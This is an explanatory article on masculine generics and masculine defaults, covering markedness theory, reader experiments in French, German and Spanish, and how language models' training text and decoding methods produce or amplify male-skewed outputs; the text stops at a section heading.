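# Masculine defaults in language models: how they arise, how they are measured and whether they harm

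## What does it mean for the masculine to be the default form?

A masculine default is a tendency to choose a masculine word or a male character when nothing in the context calls for one. Many languages have a similar default in their grammar. A French speaker uses the masculine plural, *étudiants*, for a mixed group of students, while the feminine *étudiantes* is used only for groups of women. People also default to the masculine where grammar leaves the choice open, such as when they picture an unnamed pedestrian in a story as a man. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many translation tools, learn from text that people wrote, and the same default appears in the models' sentences, characters and translations.

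A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next word throughout an enormous body of human writing, and they adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors. In instruction tuning, they train it further on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing the text.

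Researchers who study bias in these systems distinguish several kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from the way a system depicts a group or leaves it out, for instance in stories where women hardly appear. Allocative harm means that a group gets less of some resource or opportunity, as when hiring software passes over women's applications. A quality-of-service gap means that a system works less well for some users than for others. For instance, a woman may have to correct more errors in a translated letter about herself than a man would. Whether a masculine default counts as any of these harms is disputed. The answer depends partly on what a masculine form means, which linguists have argued about since the 1930s.

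### Marked and unmarked forms

The idea of a default form goes back to the Prague School, a circle of linguists active in Czechoslovakia between the world wars. One of them, Nikolai Trubetzkoy, noticed that in some pairs of sounds one member has a "mark" that the other lacks. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) gives the example of German, which has both *t* and *d* but allows only *t* at the end of a syllable. By Trubetzkoy's reasoning, *d* is the marked sound, and *t* is the one that remains where the contrast disappears. In 1932 his colleague Roman Jakobson extended the idea to grammar and vocabulary, as *The Sense of Grammar* recounts.

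Jakobson's best-known example uses two Russian nouns for a donkey, the masculine *osël* and the feminine *oslica*, which is formed with a suffix. *Gender markedness* (Bobaljik and Zocca, 2010) explains how they behave in dialogue. Someone who sees an animal of unknown sex can ask "Is that an *osël*?" and get the answer "Yes, actually it's an *oslica*." If the question is "Is that an *oslica*?" and the animal is male, the answer has to be "no", because "yes" would be a contradiction.

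English speakers can run the same test with *lion* and *lioness*. Jakobson concluded that a speaker who uses the feminine form asserts that the animal is female, whereas a speaker who uses the masculine form asserts nothing about its sex. *Lioness* is therefore marked in two ways, by its extra suffix and by its narrower meaning. Lindemann's *Markedness in Gendered Speech* gives the example "There are 1,905 lions in Southeast Angola", which counts animals of both sexes. If *lionesses* replaced *lions*, the sentence would no longer describe the whole population.

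The unmarked form also has a narrower use, referring only to men, and this causes most of the trouble with gender. In another of Lindemann's examples, the Screen Actors Guild represents nearly 200,000 "film actors", a phrase that includes women, whereas the "Best Supporting Actor" Oscar that Sam Rockwell won is only for men. Readers can't tell from the word *actor* alone which meaning is intended. Someone asked "Who is your favorite actor?" may not know whether women are eligible, and Lindemann gives this "slipperiness" as a reason why some people avoid *actress* altogether.

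Jakobson explained the narrow reading as an inference. When a speaker says *actor* although *actress* was available, the listener concludes that the person is not a woman. On this account, listeners infer "male" from the speaker's choice of word, and it is not part of the word's meaning. Haspelmath doubts that inference fully explains the narrow reading. A bus is a kind of vehicle just as a lioness is a kind of lion, yet nobody answers "Is that a bus?" with "No, a vehicle." Many English speakers do accept "Is that a lioness? No, a lion." He argues that for them the narrow reading must already have begun to turn into a convention, which speakers learn word by word.

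### Actor and prince

In some pairs the general reading does not exist at all. *Prince* and *princess* look just like *lion* and *lioness*, with the same suffix on the feminine, but a room containing one prince and three princesses does not contain four princes. To separate the two sorts of noun, Bobaljik and Zocca use ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can supply from earlier in the sentence. Compare:

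- John is an actor, and Mary is too.
- Mary is an actress, and John is too.
- John is a prince, and Mary is too.
- Mary is a princess, and John is too.

The listener has to fill the gap after "is" with the noun that came before. The first sentence then becomes "Mary is an actor", which works because *actor* leaves gender open. The second becomes "John is an actress", which clashes. Both of the royal sentences fail too. If *prince* left gender open as *actor* does, the third sentence would be acceptable, since it becomes "Mary is a prince". So *prince* must already mean "male", even though it has no suffix to signal this.

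Bobaljik and Zocca found this exception in all six languages they surveyed, mainly among titles of nobility and, less consistently, among words for relatives. They suspect it arose because European titles passed to men first, and a king's wife became a queen while a queen's husband did not become a king. Brazilian Portuguese offers some support for this guess. It has two feminine forms of *embaixador* ("ambassador"): *embaixadora* for a woman who holds the post and *embaixatriz* for an ambassador's wife. The sentence "João is *embaixador*, and Maria is too" works only if Maria holds the post herself.

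These judgments came at first from small numbers of speakers. To test them, Sprouse, Messick and Bobaljik, in *Gender asymmetries in ellipsis*, asked people recruited online to rate sentences like the four above on a seven-point scale, and kept the ratings of 2,612 participants. For each of 16 noun pairs they measured how far the ratings fell when the name and the noun clashed, and whether the fall was larger for the feminine noun than for the masculine one.

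Seven of the eight pairs predicted to show the asymmetry did so, including *actor/actress*, *waiter/waitress* and *landlord/landlady*. The exception was *widow/widower*, in which the male form is, unusually, the longer one. *Prince/princess*, *brother/sister* and *husband/wife* showed no significant asymmetry, also as predicted. *Count/countess* and *baron/baroness* did show one, perhaps because American participants seldom meet counts and barons and are unsure what the words imply. Participants also accepted the full sentence "John is an actor and Mary is an actor too", so the general reading of *actor* does not depend on leaving out the second *actor*.

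Haspelmath proposed a rival explanation that doesn't rely on markedness. On this account, the masculine word comes to cover everybody when the feminine word is rare. *Queen* is common relative to *king*, so *king* refers only to men, whereas the word for a female dog is rare relative to *dog*, so *dog* covers both sexes. Bobaljik and Zocca's counts from a large collection of British texts had already cast doubt on this idea. *Duke* outnumbers *duchess* by 4.2 to 1, a wider margin than *actor* has over *actress* (3.4 to 1), yet *duke* refers only to men, while *actor* can also refer to women.

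Sprouse and colleagues then ran a second experiment on 58 pairs, nearly all that exist in English, and compared the size of each pair's asymmetry with the relative frequency of its two words. Across both experiments, frequency accounted for at most 5% of the variation. This is strong evidence against a simple frequency account, at least for English nouns.

Haspelmath objects more broadly to the term "marked", and the experiments do not settle this objection. He counts twelve senses in which linguists use the word, including "hard to pronounce" and "rare", and he would rather drop it. He also argues that sorting nouns into marked and unmarked hides how differently the pairs behave. The German plural *Ärzte* ("doctors") can cover men and women, and a patient looking for an *Arzt* may be content with a woman. But a speaker who has just said they saw an *Arzt* cannot add that it was an *Ärztin*,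 a woman doctor. Spanish *padre* ("father") is narrower still, because only its plural, *padres*, can include a mother.

This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but the asymmetry remains, since neither *Ärztin* nor *madre* ever includes a man. It also suggests that the masculine is most general in the plural, or when the speaker has nobody particular in mind, and least general when it refers to one known person.

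### Three kinds of language

How often a speaker has to choose between a masculine and a feminine form depends on the language. In a grammatical-gender language such as French, German or Italian, every noun has a gender, even "table" and "book", and related words agree with it. English marks gender mainly on pronouns, with a few leftovers such as *actress*. A genderless language such as Turkish marks it on neither nouns nor pronouns, although it has separate words for "woman" and "man".

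| Meaning | French | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several students, men and women | Les étudiants ont participé | The students took part | Öğrenciler katıldı |
| Several students, all women | Les étudiantes ont participé | The students took part | Öğrenciler katıldı |
| One man | Il a participé | He took part | O katıldı |
| One woman | Elle a participé | She took part | O katıldı |

The French speaker chooses a gender in every row, the English speaker only when using a pronoun, and the Turkish speaker never. A translator of *O katıldı* into English must therefore add a gender or find a wording that avoids one. French speakers can also avoid the choice, for example by using epicene nouns, whose form stays the same whatever the person's gender. *Les élèves ont participé* ("the pupils took part") is correct for boys, girls or both.

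The first row of the French column contains a masculine generic, a grammatically masculine form used for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. English had a close equivalent in the generic *he*, as in "The reader should temper his expectations". Some linguists think the label "masculine" misdescribes such forms. Baggio argues in *Getting Rid of MASC* that Italian grammar has no masculine feature. On this account, feminine nouns contain a feminine feature, and the nouns that textbooks call masculine lack it. This restates Jakobson's idea in the terms of modern syntax, and it would make the masculine a natural choice for mixed groups.

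The default can also be feminine. Haspelmath points to Jarawara, an Amazonian language that uses the feminine for someone of unknown sex.

### A rule, a habit and a stereotype

A masculine generic is a rule of grammar. Under the traditional French rule, a group of ninety-nine female students and one male student is called *étudiants*, and a writer who follows the rule may have no particular picture of the group in mind. Simone de Beauvoir wrote in *The Second Sex* (1949) that man is both the positive and the neutral, and she took the use of "man" for human beings in general as a sign of this. She saw in society the double role that Jakobson had found in words, with men treated as ordinary human beings and women as a special case.

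The psychological side of her claim is known as the "people = male" bias, which Jeanette Silveira described in 1980 as a habit of taking a person to be male when nothing indicates gender. The habit occurs even without masculine generics. English nouns such as *pedestrian* have no gender, but English speakers still tend to imagine a man. When Davis Merritt and Kok (1995) had people read a story about a character with a gender-neutral name and no pronouns, about three quarters of them labelled the character male. Speakers of Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, could have the same habit. Experiments on readers can test whether masculine generics strengthen it in languages that have them.

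A stereotype differs from a masculine default because it depends on the role or trait. Many people expect a nurse to be a woman and an engineer to be a man, whereas a masculine default makes "he" more likely whatever the job. Someone who writes "the engineer ... he" could therefore be acting on either. A person or program that writes "she" for every nurse may still have a masculine default, which the stereotype outweighs in that case.

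The default is easiest to see in roles that people associate with neither gender. For example, one group of participants in Boyce and colleagues (2019) estimated that 49% of bakers are women, so there was almost no gender stereotype. Yet when other participants continued a short story about a baker, they wrote "she" only about 30% of the time.

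## Do people read a masculine generic as neutral?

In French grammar, the masculine plural *étudiants* ("students") can refer to men and women alike. Psychologists have tested whether readers interpret such words as neutral, and in most of their experiments masculine generics brought men to mind more readily than women. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, and critics dispute how much of it comes from grammar.

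Readers may know that a masculine plural can include women and still think first of men. Most experiments therefore test people's responses rather than their knowledge of the rule. Researchers measure how readily people accept a sentence about women, how many women they name, how many women they expect in a group, or whose picture they choose. Some of these tasks also work on language models.

### Spies, singers and beauticians

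In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (2008), Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues showed participants pairs of sentences. The first introduced a group by its role, for example some spies. The second mentioned one or more women or men in the group, and participants judged whether it was a sensible continuation. In French and German the role appeared in the masculine plural, which can describe a mixed group, so a continuation about women is just as correct as one about men.

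People tend to associate spies with men, beauticians with women and singers with neither. English-speaking participants followed these associations, accepting women more readily among beauticians and men more readily among spies. French and German speakers accepted men more readily in all three roles, even among beauticians. They could still accept the women, but took 242 milliseconds longer on average.

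English nouns such as *beautician* have no grammatical gender, so the contrast suggests that the masculine form overrode the stereotype in French and German. But the speakers of each language may differ in more than their grammar. *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, by Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp, describes a 2012 follow-up in which Gygax's team reminded participants that the masculine can be generic. The male bias shrank but did not disappear.

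Some of the bias in this task appears even without a masculine noun. In *Neutral is not fair enough*, Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023) used French epicene nouns such as *élève* ("pupil"). They chose nouns beginning with a vowel so that the article would shorten to *l'* and not show gender either. After a sentence about *l'élève*, 47 psychology students judged a continuation beginning with *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she").

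Other students had rated the 22 nouns as close to evenly split between men and women, yet a male bias remained. The bias may come from the habit of assuming an unspecified person is male, or partly from *il* itself, which French speakers also use for someone of unknown gender. In a second experiment by Spinelli and colleagues, a contracted form that shows both genders, as in *un·e enfant* ("a child"), gave more balanced results than these nouns did.

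### Naming three politicians

In another design, people name examples. In 2001 Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun had 90 German speakers name three athletes, three politicians, three singers and three television hosts. The researchers counted how many of the people named were women, while the participants believed that the study was testing their knowledge of the media. Some participants read the masculine plural, *Politiker*. Others read the word pair *Politikerinnen und Politiker* ("female and male politicians") or the "internal I", *PolitikerInnen*, a written form that merges the two.

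Participants who read one of the gender-fair forms named more women, by 0.59 standard deviations. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.14 to 1.04 standard deviations.

Two teams later repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Keith, Hartwig and Richter (2022), in *Ladies First or Ladies Last*, preregistered their study and asked 344 participants to name celebrities in six categories. Participants again named fewer women when the question used the masculine form than when it used one of three gender-fair alternatives, with differences of 0.71 to 1.12 standard deviations. The male bias tended to be stronger among the names participants gave later. Keith and colleagues suggest that a few prominent women come to mind quickly, after which men dominate.

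The largest version, *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024), had 2,697 participants, recruited by twelve labs in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In its close replication of the 2001 study, which used 1,479 of them, people who read a gender-fair form named more women than people who read the masculine, by 0.84 standard deviations. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 80% of the gender-fair group would have named more women than the average person in the masculine group.

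That figure combines two forms with very different effects. Participants named an average of 2.5 women out of twelve celebrities after the masculine, 3.6 after the word pair and 5.5 after the internal I. The difference from the masculine was 0.51 standard deviations for the word pair and 1.37 for the internal I.

Misreading explains some of the larger effect. *PolitikerInnen* differs from the purely feminine *Politikerinnen* only in its capital I, and 8% of the people who saw the internal I named only women, mostly because they thought the question asked for women. The internal I still led people to name the most women after Brohmer and colleagues removed such participants, but the result for the word pair is a safer guide to the masculine form's effect.

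Comparing a masculine form with a gender-fair one can't show whether the masculine makes people think of fewer women or the gender-fair form makes them think of more. Brohmer and colleagues therefore gave some participants a neutral wording, along the lines of "persons in the domain of politics". These participants named about 19% more women than those who read the masculine, and the gender-fair word pair added roughly another 19% on top of that. Compared with the neutral wording, the masculine thus seems to lower the number of women named by about as much as the word pair raises it.

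The first half of this result depends on which participants are included. Among those who read the masculine, 12% named no women, and most of the people who named only men said they had thought the question was about men. When Brohmer and colleagues excluded participants who had misread a form in this way, the masculine no longer differed significantly from the neutral wording. But reading *Politiker* as "male politicians" is the effect the experiment was designed to detect, so there is a good case for keeping these participants in.

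The naming task gives similar results in other languages. Roos and De Mulder (2025) asked 130 Dutch speakers for the first three people they could think of in a category. Participants named more people other than men when the category was given as a word pair, such as *zangers/zangeressen* ("male singers/female singers"), than when it was given in the masculine. In France, Brauer and Landry (2008) asked people to name a possible prime minister. According to Spinelli and colleagues, respondents named nearly three times as many women when the question used *candidat/candidate* as when it used only *candidat*.

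A form that prompts people to name more women does not necessarily make their answers more accurate. About half of the names given after the internal I were women's, although the same participants thought men were more prominent in five of the six categories. To tell whether a form corrects a bias or creates a new one, researchers need a benchmark for how many women people would otherwise expect.

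### How many women were at the gathering?

Xiao and colleagues had such a benchmark from an earlier survey, in which French speakers estimated the proportions of men and women in hundreds of roles on a scale that showed both the masculine and the feminine form. They then wrote a short text about a professional gathering. Each reader saw one profession in one form: the masculine plural (*musiciens*), the word pair (*musiciens et musiciennes*) or a contracted form with dots (*musicien.ne.s*). After reading, they estimated the percentages of men and women at the gathering.

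The first study had 153 participants and used professions that people associate with neither gender. The second had 305 and used professions with a clear stereotype. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share of women that readers estimated and the share expected from the survey.

| Professions | Share of women expected | Masculine | Word pair | Contracted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
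| Neutral, such as musicians | 49% | −11 | −1 | −1 |
| Male-stereotyped, such as electricians | 19% | +7 | +19 | +19 |
| Female-stereotyped, such as cashiers | 78% | −20 | −18 | −12 |

For neutral professions, the masculine form lowered the estimated share of women by 11 points, while both gender-fair forms brought the estimates back to the level people expected. For electricians and similar jobs, the gender-fair forms led readers to imagine about twice as many women as the survey predicted. For cashiers and similar jobs, readers estimated too few women with all three forms, although the contracted form came closest.

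Xiao and colleagues conclude that gender-fair forms create a female bias in male-stereotyped professions. With the word pair, however, readers overestimated the share of women by 19 points where few were expected and underestimated it by 18 points where many were expected. These similar errors in opposite directions could also arise if people drift towards an even split when asked about a single unfamiliar gathering. Estimates with the masculine show the same drift, but are shifted towards men overall.

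It is less clear whether the masculine matters more in some jobs than in others. The second study showed no overall difference in the effect of wording between male- and female-stereotyped jobs. When Xiao and colleagues added data from a pilot, for a total of 447 participants, gender-fair forms raised the estimates more in male-stereotyped jobs. The difference was small, which may be why only some earlier studies found it.

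### Choosing a candidate's picture

*Los candidatos* is the Spanish masculine plural for "the candidates", often used in job advertisements. *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 837 people, 52% of them women, read a profile in a recruitment setting and then chose a picture of a woman or a man. The profile used one of four wordings: the masculine, forms that name both genders, epicene nouns, or the new ending *-e* (*les candidates*), which some Spanish speakers use to include non-binary people.

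Participants chose a woman least often after the masculine form and most often after the *-e* ending. They had to choose one person, which is closer to a real decision than estimating percentages, but choosing a picture is still very different from hiring someone. How job advertisements affect applicants is a separate question.

The wording affected people differently. After reading a text that used the masculine, men picked a male candidate significantly more often than women did. People who felt close to feminist movements or liked gender-fair language chose more women when the text used gender-fair language, but more men when it used the masculine. They may expect a writer who means both genders to say so, and therefore take a plain masculine to mean men. If so, the spread of gender-fair language could make the masculine less generic.

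Results from German are mixed. Braun, Sczesny and Stahlberg (2005) also found a stronger male bias after the masculine among people with positive attitudes to gender-fair language, and explained it in much the same way. Brohmer and colleagues found that people with favourable attitudes named somewhat more women in general, but that the wording affected them about as much as everybody else. However, they had planned their sample to detect the main effect, and ruling out a difference of this kind between groups takes many more participants.

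### Does the feminine form compete?

One explanation for the male bias extends Jakobson's account of *actor* and *actress* to masculine generics. A reader who sees *candidat* infers that the person is probably a man, because the writer could have written the feminine *candidate*. On this competition account, masculine gender does not itself indicate that the person is a man.

The account works best in the singular. In the plural, a writer who avoids the all-female *étudiantes* tells the reader only that the group may include at least one man. To conclude that the group is mostly male, the reader would have to assume something more, perhaps that a writer with women in mind would have written *étudiants et étudiantes*.

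Some French nouns make it possible to test this idea because their grammatical gender is fixed, whatever the gender of the person. *Une personne* ("a person") is always feminine and *un individu* ("an individual") is always masculine, even when they refer to the same man or woman. *Individu* has no feminine counterpart in ordinary use to compete with it. If competition were the whole explanation, readers should not associate *individu* with men any more than they do *personne*.

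*Experimental investigations around gender-fair language* (Storme, 2026) reports several experiments with such nouns. In the first, by Storme and Laura Delaloye Saillen, 60 French speakers read sentences built on 14 pairs of similar nouns. In one sentence, a singing star, called either *une vedette* (feminine) or *un talent* (masculine), was invited to chair a jury. Participants rated the person's gender from 1 (certainly a man) to 7 (certainly a woman). They also guessed the person's age and education, which made the study's purpose less obvious.

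The masculine nouns led to more male answers than the feminine ones. In newer experiments with Manon Dhuicque and Sharon Peperkamp, Storme found the same difference with 18 pairs of nouns, both among 108 people who read the sentences and among 108 who heard them. The difference grew when another word in the sentence agreed with the noun, as in *arrivé* or *arrivée* ("arrived"). This happened even in the spoken version, where the two endings sound the same.

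These results are strong evidence that competition from a feminine form is not the only cause of the bias, since the bias appeared where no such form was available. Competition may still contribute when a feminine form exists, and measuring how much would require directly comparing nouns like *individu* with nouns like *candidat*.

In Storme's study, masculine nouns such as *un talent* made readers lean towards a man, but feminine nouns such as *une vedette* left them roughly undecided rather than leaning towards a woman. Storme suggests that readers may have a general male bias, which the feminine gender only cancels out. Stereotypes could also explain the difference, because there are too few of these nouns for him to have matched the masculine and feminine ones by the kinds of people they describe.

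### What a longer wording suggests

A second proposal concerns what readers infer from the alternative to the masculine, whereas competition concerns what they infer from the masculine itself. Speakers usually choose the shortest expression that will do, so a longer one suggests that something is out of the ordinary. For example, saying "she caused the car to stop" instead of "she stopped the car" suggests that she did not simply use the brake. Linguists call this inference a markedness implicature.

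Yeaton, Muelas-Gil and Scontras, in *Gender-inclusive language as a Rational Speech Act in Spanish*, apply the idea to word pairs. *Bomberos o bomberas* ("male or female firefighters") is longer than *bomberos*, so a listener may infer that the speaker chose it because this group of firefighters includes more women than usual. By the same reasoning, the longer wording for nurses, who are mostly women, should make listeners think of more men.

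Yeaton and colleagues put this reasoning into a computational model. The speaker in the model can use the masculine plural, the feminine plural or both as a pair, or say nothing, and the pair takes the most effort. The listener starts from the usual share of women in the job and infers which kind of group would have made the pair worth that effort. The model's predictions matched people's answers in direction and, moderately well, in size.

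Spanish students rated 55 jobs on a scale from 1 (only men) to 9 (only women). Thirty-eight students saw the masculine form of each job title, and 24 saw the masculine and feminine forms as a pair. As predicted, the pair made the largest difference in the most male-stereotyped jobs. Yeaton and colleagues report that the effect reversed in female-stereotyped jobs, where the pair led students to expect more men.

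Their own figures do not quite support this. In the equation they fitted to the ratings, the pair raises a job's score by about 0.89 − 0.10 × *s*, where *s* is the score that other students gave the job in a separate survey. A strongly male job with a score of 2 moves about 0.7 points towards women. For a strongly female job with a score of 8, the effect shrinks to about 0.1 points but does not change sign.

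In Xiao and colleagues' French data, too, the word pair did not reduce the share of women in female-stereotyped jobs. The share rose by about two points, which was not a significant difference. Storme's most recent study, with Martin Storme, gives the theory more support. When 180 French speakers estimated the share of women addressed by job advertisements, their answers followed the stereotype less closely after word pairs than after gender-neutral nouns. Word pairs do seem to weaken stereotypes, but it is still unclear whether they bring more men to mind in female-stereotyped jobs.

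### What the critics say

A German critique that Worldcrunch published in translation collects objections from several linguists and the philosopher Philipp Hübl. One is that the experiments confuse the effects of grammar with those of stereotypes. Speakers of Turkish, Hungarian and Japanese also mostly picture men when they hear of pilots or soldiers, although their languages have no grammatical gender. On this view, people think of men because most pilots and soldiers are men, and changing the wording will not alter that.

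The objection is persuasive as an explanation of why men come out ahead overall, because the masculine form cannot cause a bias that appears without it. In the study by Brohmer and colleagues, participants named mostly men even after the neutral wording. *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* describes an experiment by Lindqvist and colleagues (2019) in which English speakers who read about "the applicant" for a gender-neutral job were more likely to choose a man's picture.

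Stereotypes do not explain why the answers changed with the wording. Brohmer and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so each group should have held similar beliefs about politicians and singers. The effect also remained when they controlled for how prominent each participant thought women were in each category. Xiao and colleagues found an 11-point male bias even for professions that people regard as evenly split between men and women.

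Critics also point out that some of the effects are small. The Worldcrunch article cites a celebrity-naming experiment in which the word pair raised the average number of women named from 2.4 to 2.7 out of twelve, and a test with schoolchildren in which it made almost no difference. The linguist Franz Rainer argues that hardly any bias remains once readers have some context.

The first of these figures now looks too low. In Brohmer and colleagues' much larger sample, the same change of wording raised the average from 2.5 to 3.6. But in Yeaton and colleagues' experiment, the Spanish students' answers shifted by only about half a point on the nine-point scale. They were asked to describe the real situation in Spain, and a word ending is unlikely to change their beliefs about that very much. Wording seems to affect which people come to mind more than what someone believes about a profession.

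The complaint about samples was fair when many experiments had a few dozen participants, most of them female students, but it is weaker now. Brohmer and colleagues included two panels of the general public, with average ages of 48 and 54, although two thirds of their participants overall were women. *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German*, which covers 38 studies, concludes that gender-fair forms bring women to mind more, but calls for more diverse samples.

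Critics cite a 2012 study of German and Dutch speakers. According to Worldcrunch, the German speakers understood 97% of masculine plurals as gender-neutral, and 94% of those for jobs such as doctor and politician. This result and those of the other experiments can both be true. In the naming task, most people who read *Politiker* included at least one woman among their celebrities, so they cannot have taken the word to exclude women, but they named fewer women than people who read another form.

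The hardest objection to answer is that how people read a masculine generic depends on context. The Worldcrunch article gives the example of a newspaper sentence saying that 60.5 million citizens can vote in the German general election. Readers are unlikely to picture 60.5 million men, or anyone in particular. The linguist Ewa Trutkowski says that no study has tested the same word in a range of sentences. Gygax, Xiao and their colleagues did use sentences and short texts, but they wrote these for their studies and then asked readers about the people in them.

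Some research on Spanish suggests that context affects whether people read a masculine generic as male. *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* reviews a study of 54 adults in Catalonia who at first read masculine forms as male, but switched to a generic reading when certain sentences made them stop and think. In a Mexican study of 36 students, the male bias appeared only for male-stereotyped roles such as firefighters, not for neutral ones such as clients. Both samples were small, and most of the other studies on Spanish found a more general bias.

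The evidence is therefore strongest when a reader has to pick a person, by naming a politician or choosing a candidate's picture. It is much weaker for sentences like the one about the voters, where the reader has no reason to imagine an individual.

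## How does a language model learn a masculine default?

A language model learns a masculine default mainly from how often masculine forms occur in its training text. The procedure that uses the model's probabilities to choose words can then strengthen the default.

### From 70% to 100%

Suppose a collection of French texts mentions students 100 times. In 40 cases the writer means students in general or a mixed group, in 30 cases only men and in 30 cases only women. Under the traditional rule, the masculine *étudiants* appears 70 times and *étudiantes* 30 times, although the texts single out men and women equally often.

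A model now learns to predict the next word in these texts. For each prediction, the training procedure imposes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. Suppose that the preceding words give no clue to who the students are, and that the model gives *étudiants* the probability *p* and *étudiantes* the rest. The average penalty is then

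−0.7 × log *p* − 0.3 × log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *p* = 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

To write a sentence, the software has to pick one of the two forms. If it draws at random according to the probabilities (sampling), about 70 sentences in 100 will contain *étudiants*. If it always takes the most likely word (greedy decoding), all 100 will. Many systems use a setting called temperature to get a result between these two. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *étudiants* rises from 70% to 84%.

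The model learns the 70% from its training text, and the method of choosing words adds the rest. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling removes the added part but not the 70%. The model also learns from the text what kind of people the masculine form refers to. Of the form's 70 uses, 30 are about men alone and none are about women alone, so words that usually appear near mentions of men will often appear near *étudiants* too.

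### What the training text contains

Real text can be more lopsided than this. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) counts masculine and feminine references in Spanish text collections that developers commonly use. It reports about four masculine references for every feminine one in Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings, and five or six in a collection of news.

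These ratios do not measure how often the texts mention men. Xiao and Li (2026) object in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that the counts mix up grammatical gender with the gender of the people mentioned. Texts that refer specifically to men and women equally often could still produce a ratio of 4 to 1, but only if 60% of all their references were generic.

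Most of this problem does not arise with English nouns. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo, a model whose training text is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. *Homemaker* had the highest share of female words, at 85%.

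They then had the model write texts about the same occupations. In the training text, the split between male and female words was on average 25 percentage points away from even. In the output of the base model, before any instruction tuning, it was 35 points away, mostly because women became rarer still. (Instruction tuning then raised the share of women, an effect that matters for the stories chatbots write in English.)

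Part of this increase may come from how Thaler and colleagues counted. In the training text they counted words within sentences, but in the output they counted whole texts and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Many of their prompts also began with phrases like "On a typical day, the carpenter ...", which describes carpenters in general. English writers have traditionally used the generic *he* in such descriptions, so the model may simply have learned that "he" is especially common in them.

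### What writers leave unsaid

Writers tend to leave out what readers will assume anyway, and researchers call the resulting gap between text and reality reporting bias. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the example of bananas, which most people think of as yellow, even though "green banana" tends to appear in text more often than "yellow banana". The paper links this to markedness, because writers add a word when something departs from the norm. By the same logic, "female surgeon" should appear more often than "male surgeon".

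A model trained on such text learns to associate the plain noun *surgeon* more strongly with men, even though the text specifies "female" more often than "male". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a collection of texts mentions 70 male surgeons and 30 female ones, and that the writers add "female" for 20 of the women and "male" for one of the men. The plain word *surgeon* then occurs 79 times, and in 69 of these cases, or 87%, it refers to a man.

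Surprise only partly explains when writers mention gender. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) tests whether they mention it when it is unexpected, using large collections of text. If they do, "female" should appear more with male-dominated occupations and "male" more with female-dominated ones. In the largest collection, both words appeared more with female-dominated occupations. "Female surgeon" may still be more common than "male surgeon", but writers also seem to mention gender more when a job makes them think of women, which fits de Beauvoir's view of women as the special case.

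Writers also attach other labels to women more often than to men. In a 20-billion-word collection of online news, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez found that "Asian" preceded *woman* almost three times as often as it preceded *man*, after adjusting for how often each noun appeared. "Black" showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while "white" was slightly more common with *man*. The six language models they tested showed a similar pattern and were generally more likely to include race or sexuality in sentences about women.

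### What the choice of words adds

In the invented example, greedy decoding raised the masculine share from 70% to 100%. The effects measured in real models have been much smaller. Thaler and colleagues compared four ways of sampling, including a temperature of 0.7 but not greedy decoding. They found that the sampling method and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested greedy decoding on Qwen, a conventional model that writes from left to right. Greedy decoding raised the share of female main characters in stories about workers from 79% to 82%.

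The effect was small because the 100% applies only to a single context repeated many times. If a model almost always writes "she" after 80 of 100 prompts and "he" after the other 20, sampling and greedy decoding both give about 80% women. Greedy decoding makes a large difference only when many contexts slightly favour the same gender. Masculine generics may be such a case, since the same grammatical rule applies to nearly every noun. Qwen's result also shows that greedy decoding favours whichever gender is already more likely, which in these stories was female.

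Requiring a model to choose a gender can also reveal a bias that is otherwise hard to see. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines how models describe pictures in which a worker's gender is unclear. Their open-ended descriptions looked neutral. When they had to choose a gender, every model labelled florists male in 82% to 88% of cases, although 66% of American florists are women. One model's written reasoning included the fact that people associate such jobs with women, but its answer was still "male". No male-dominated occupation was labelled mostly female. A stereotype would have led the models to label florists female, so this is good evidence of a separate masculine default.

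The method of choosing words matters more in diffusion language models, a newer type that does not write from left to right. Such a model starts with a row of blanks, proposes words for all of them, keeps some of the proposals and repeats. By default, LLaDA keeps the proposals with the highest probability. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, a proposed "she" is less likely to be kept. Che and colleagues, who tested LLaDA among other models, estimated that this rule multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, which would reduce the 40% chance of "she" to 22%.

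The order in which LLaDA fills the blanks also matters, because by the time it fills in the first pronoun, it has often written other words that make a man more likely. Che and colleagues looked at stories about occupations for which the model's own probabilities were close to even. The main character was a man in 55% of these stories when the model kept one word per step, and in 80% when it kept four, which is faster.

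For stories about a manager, LLaDA initially gave a 66% probability that the manager was a woman, but only 21% of the stories it wrote had a female manager. Favouring the likelier word cannot explain this on its own, because "she" was initially the likelier word. The way LLaDA generates text reversed the preference it had learned from its training text. Conventional models do not have this problem, because sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces their probabilities exactly.

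### Is "person" closer to "man"?

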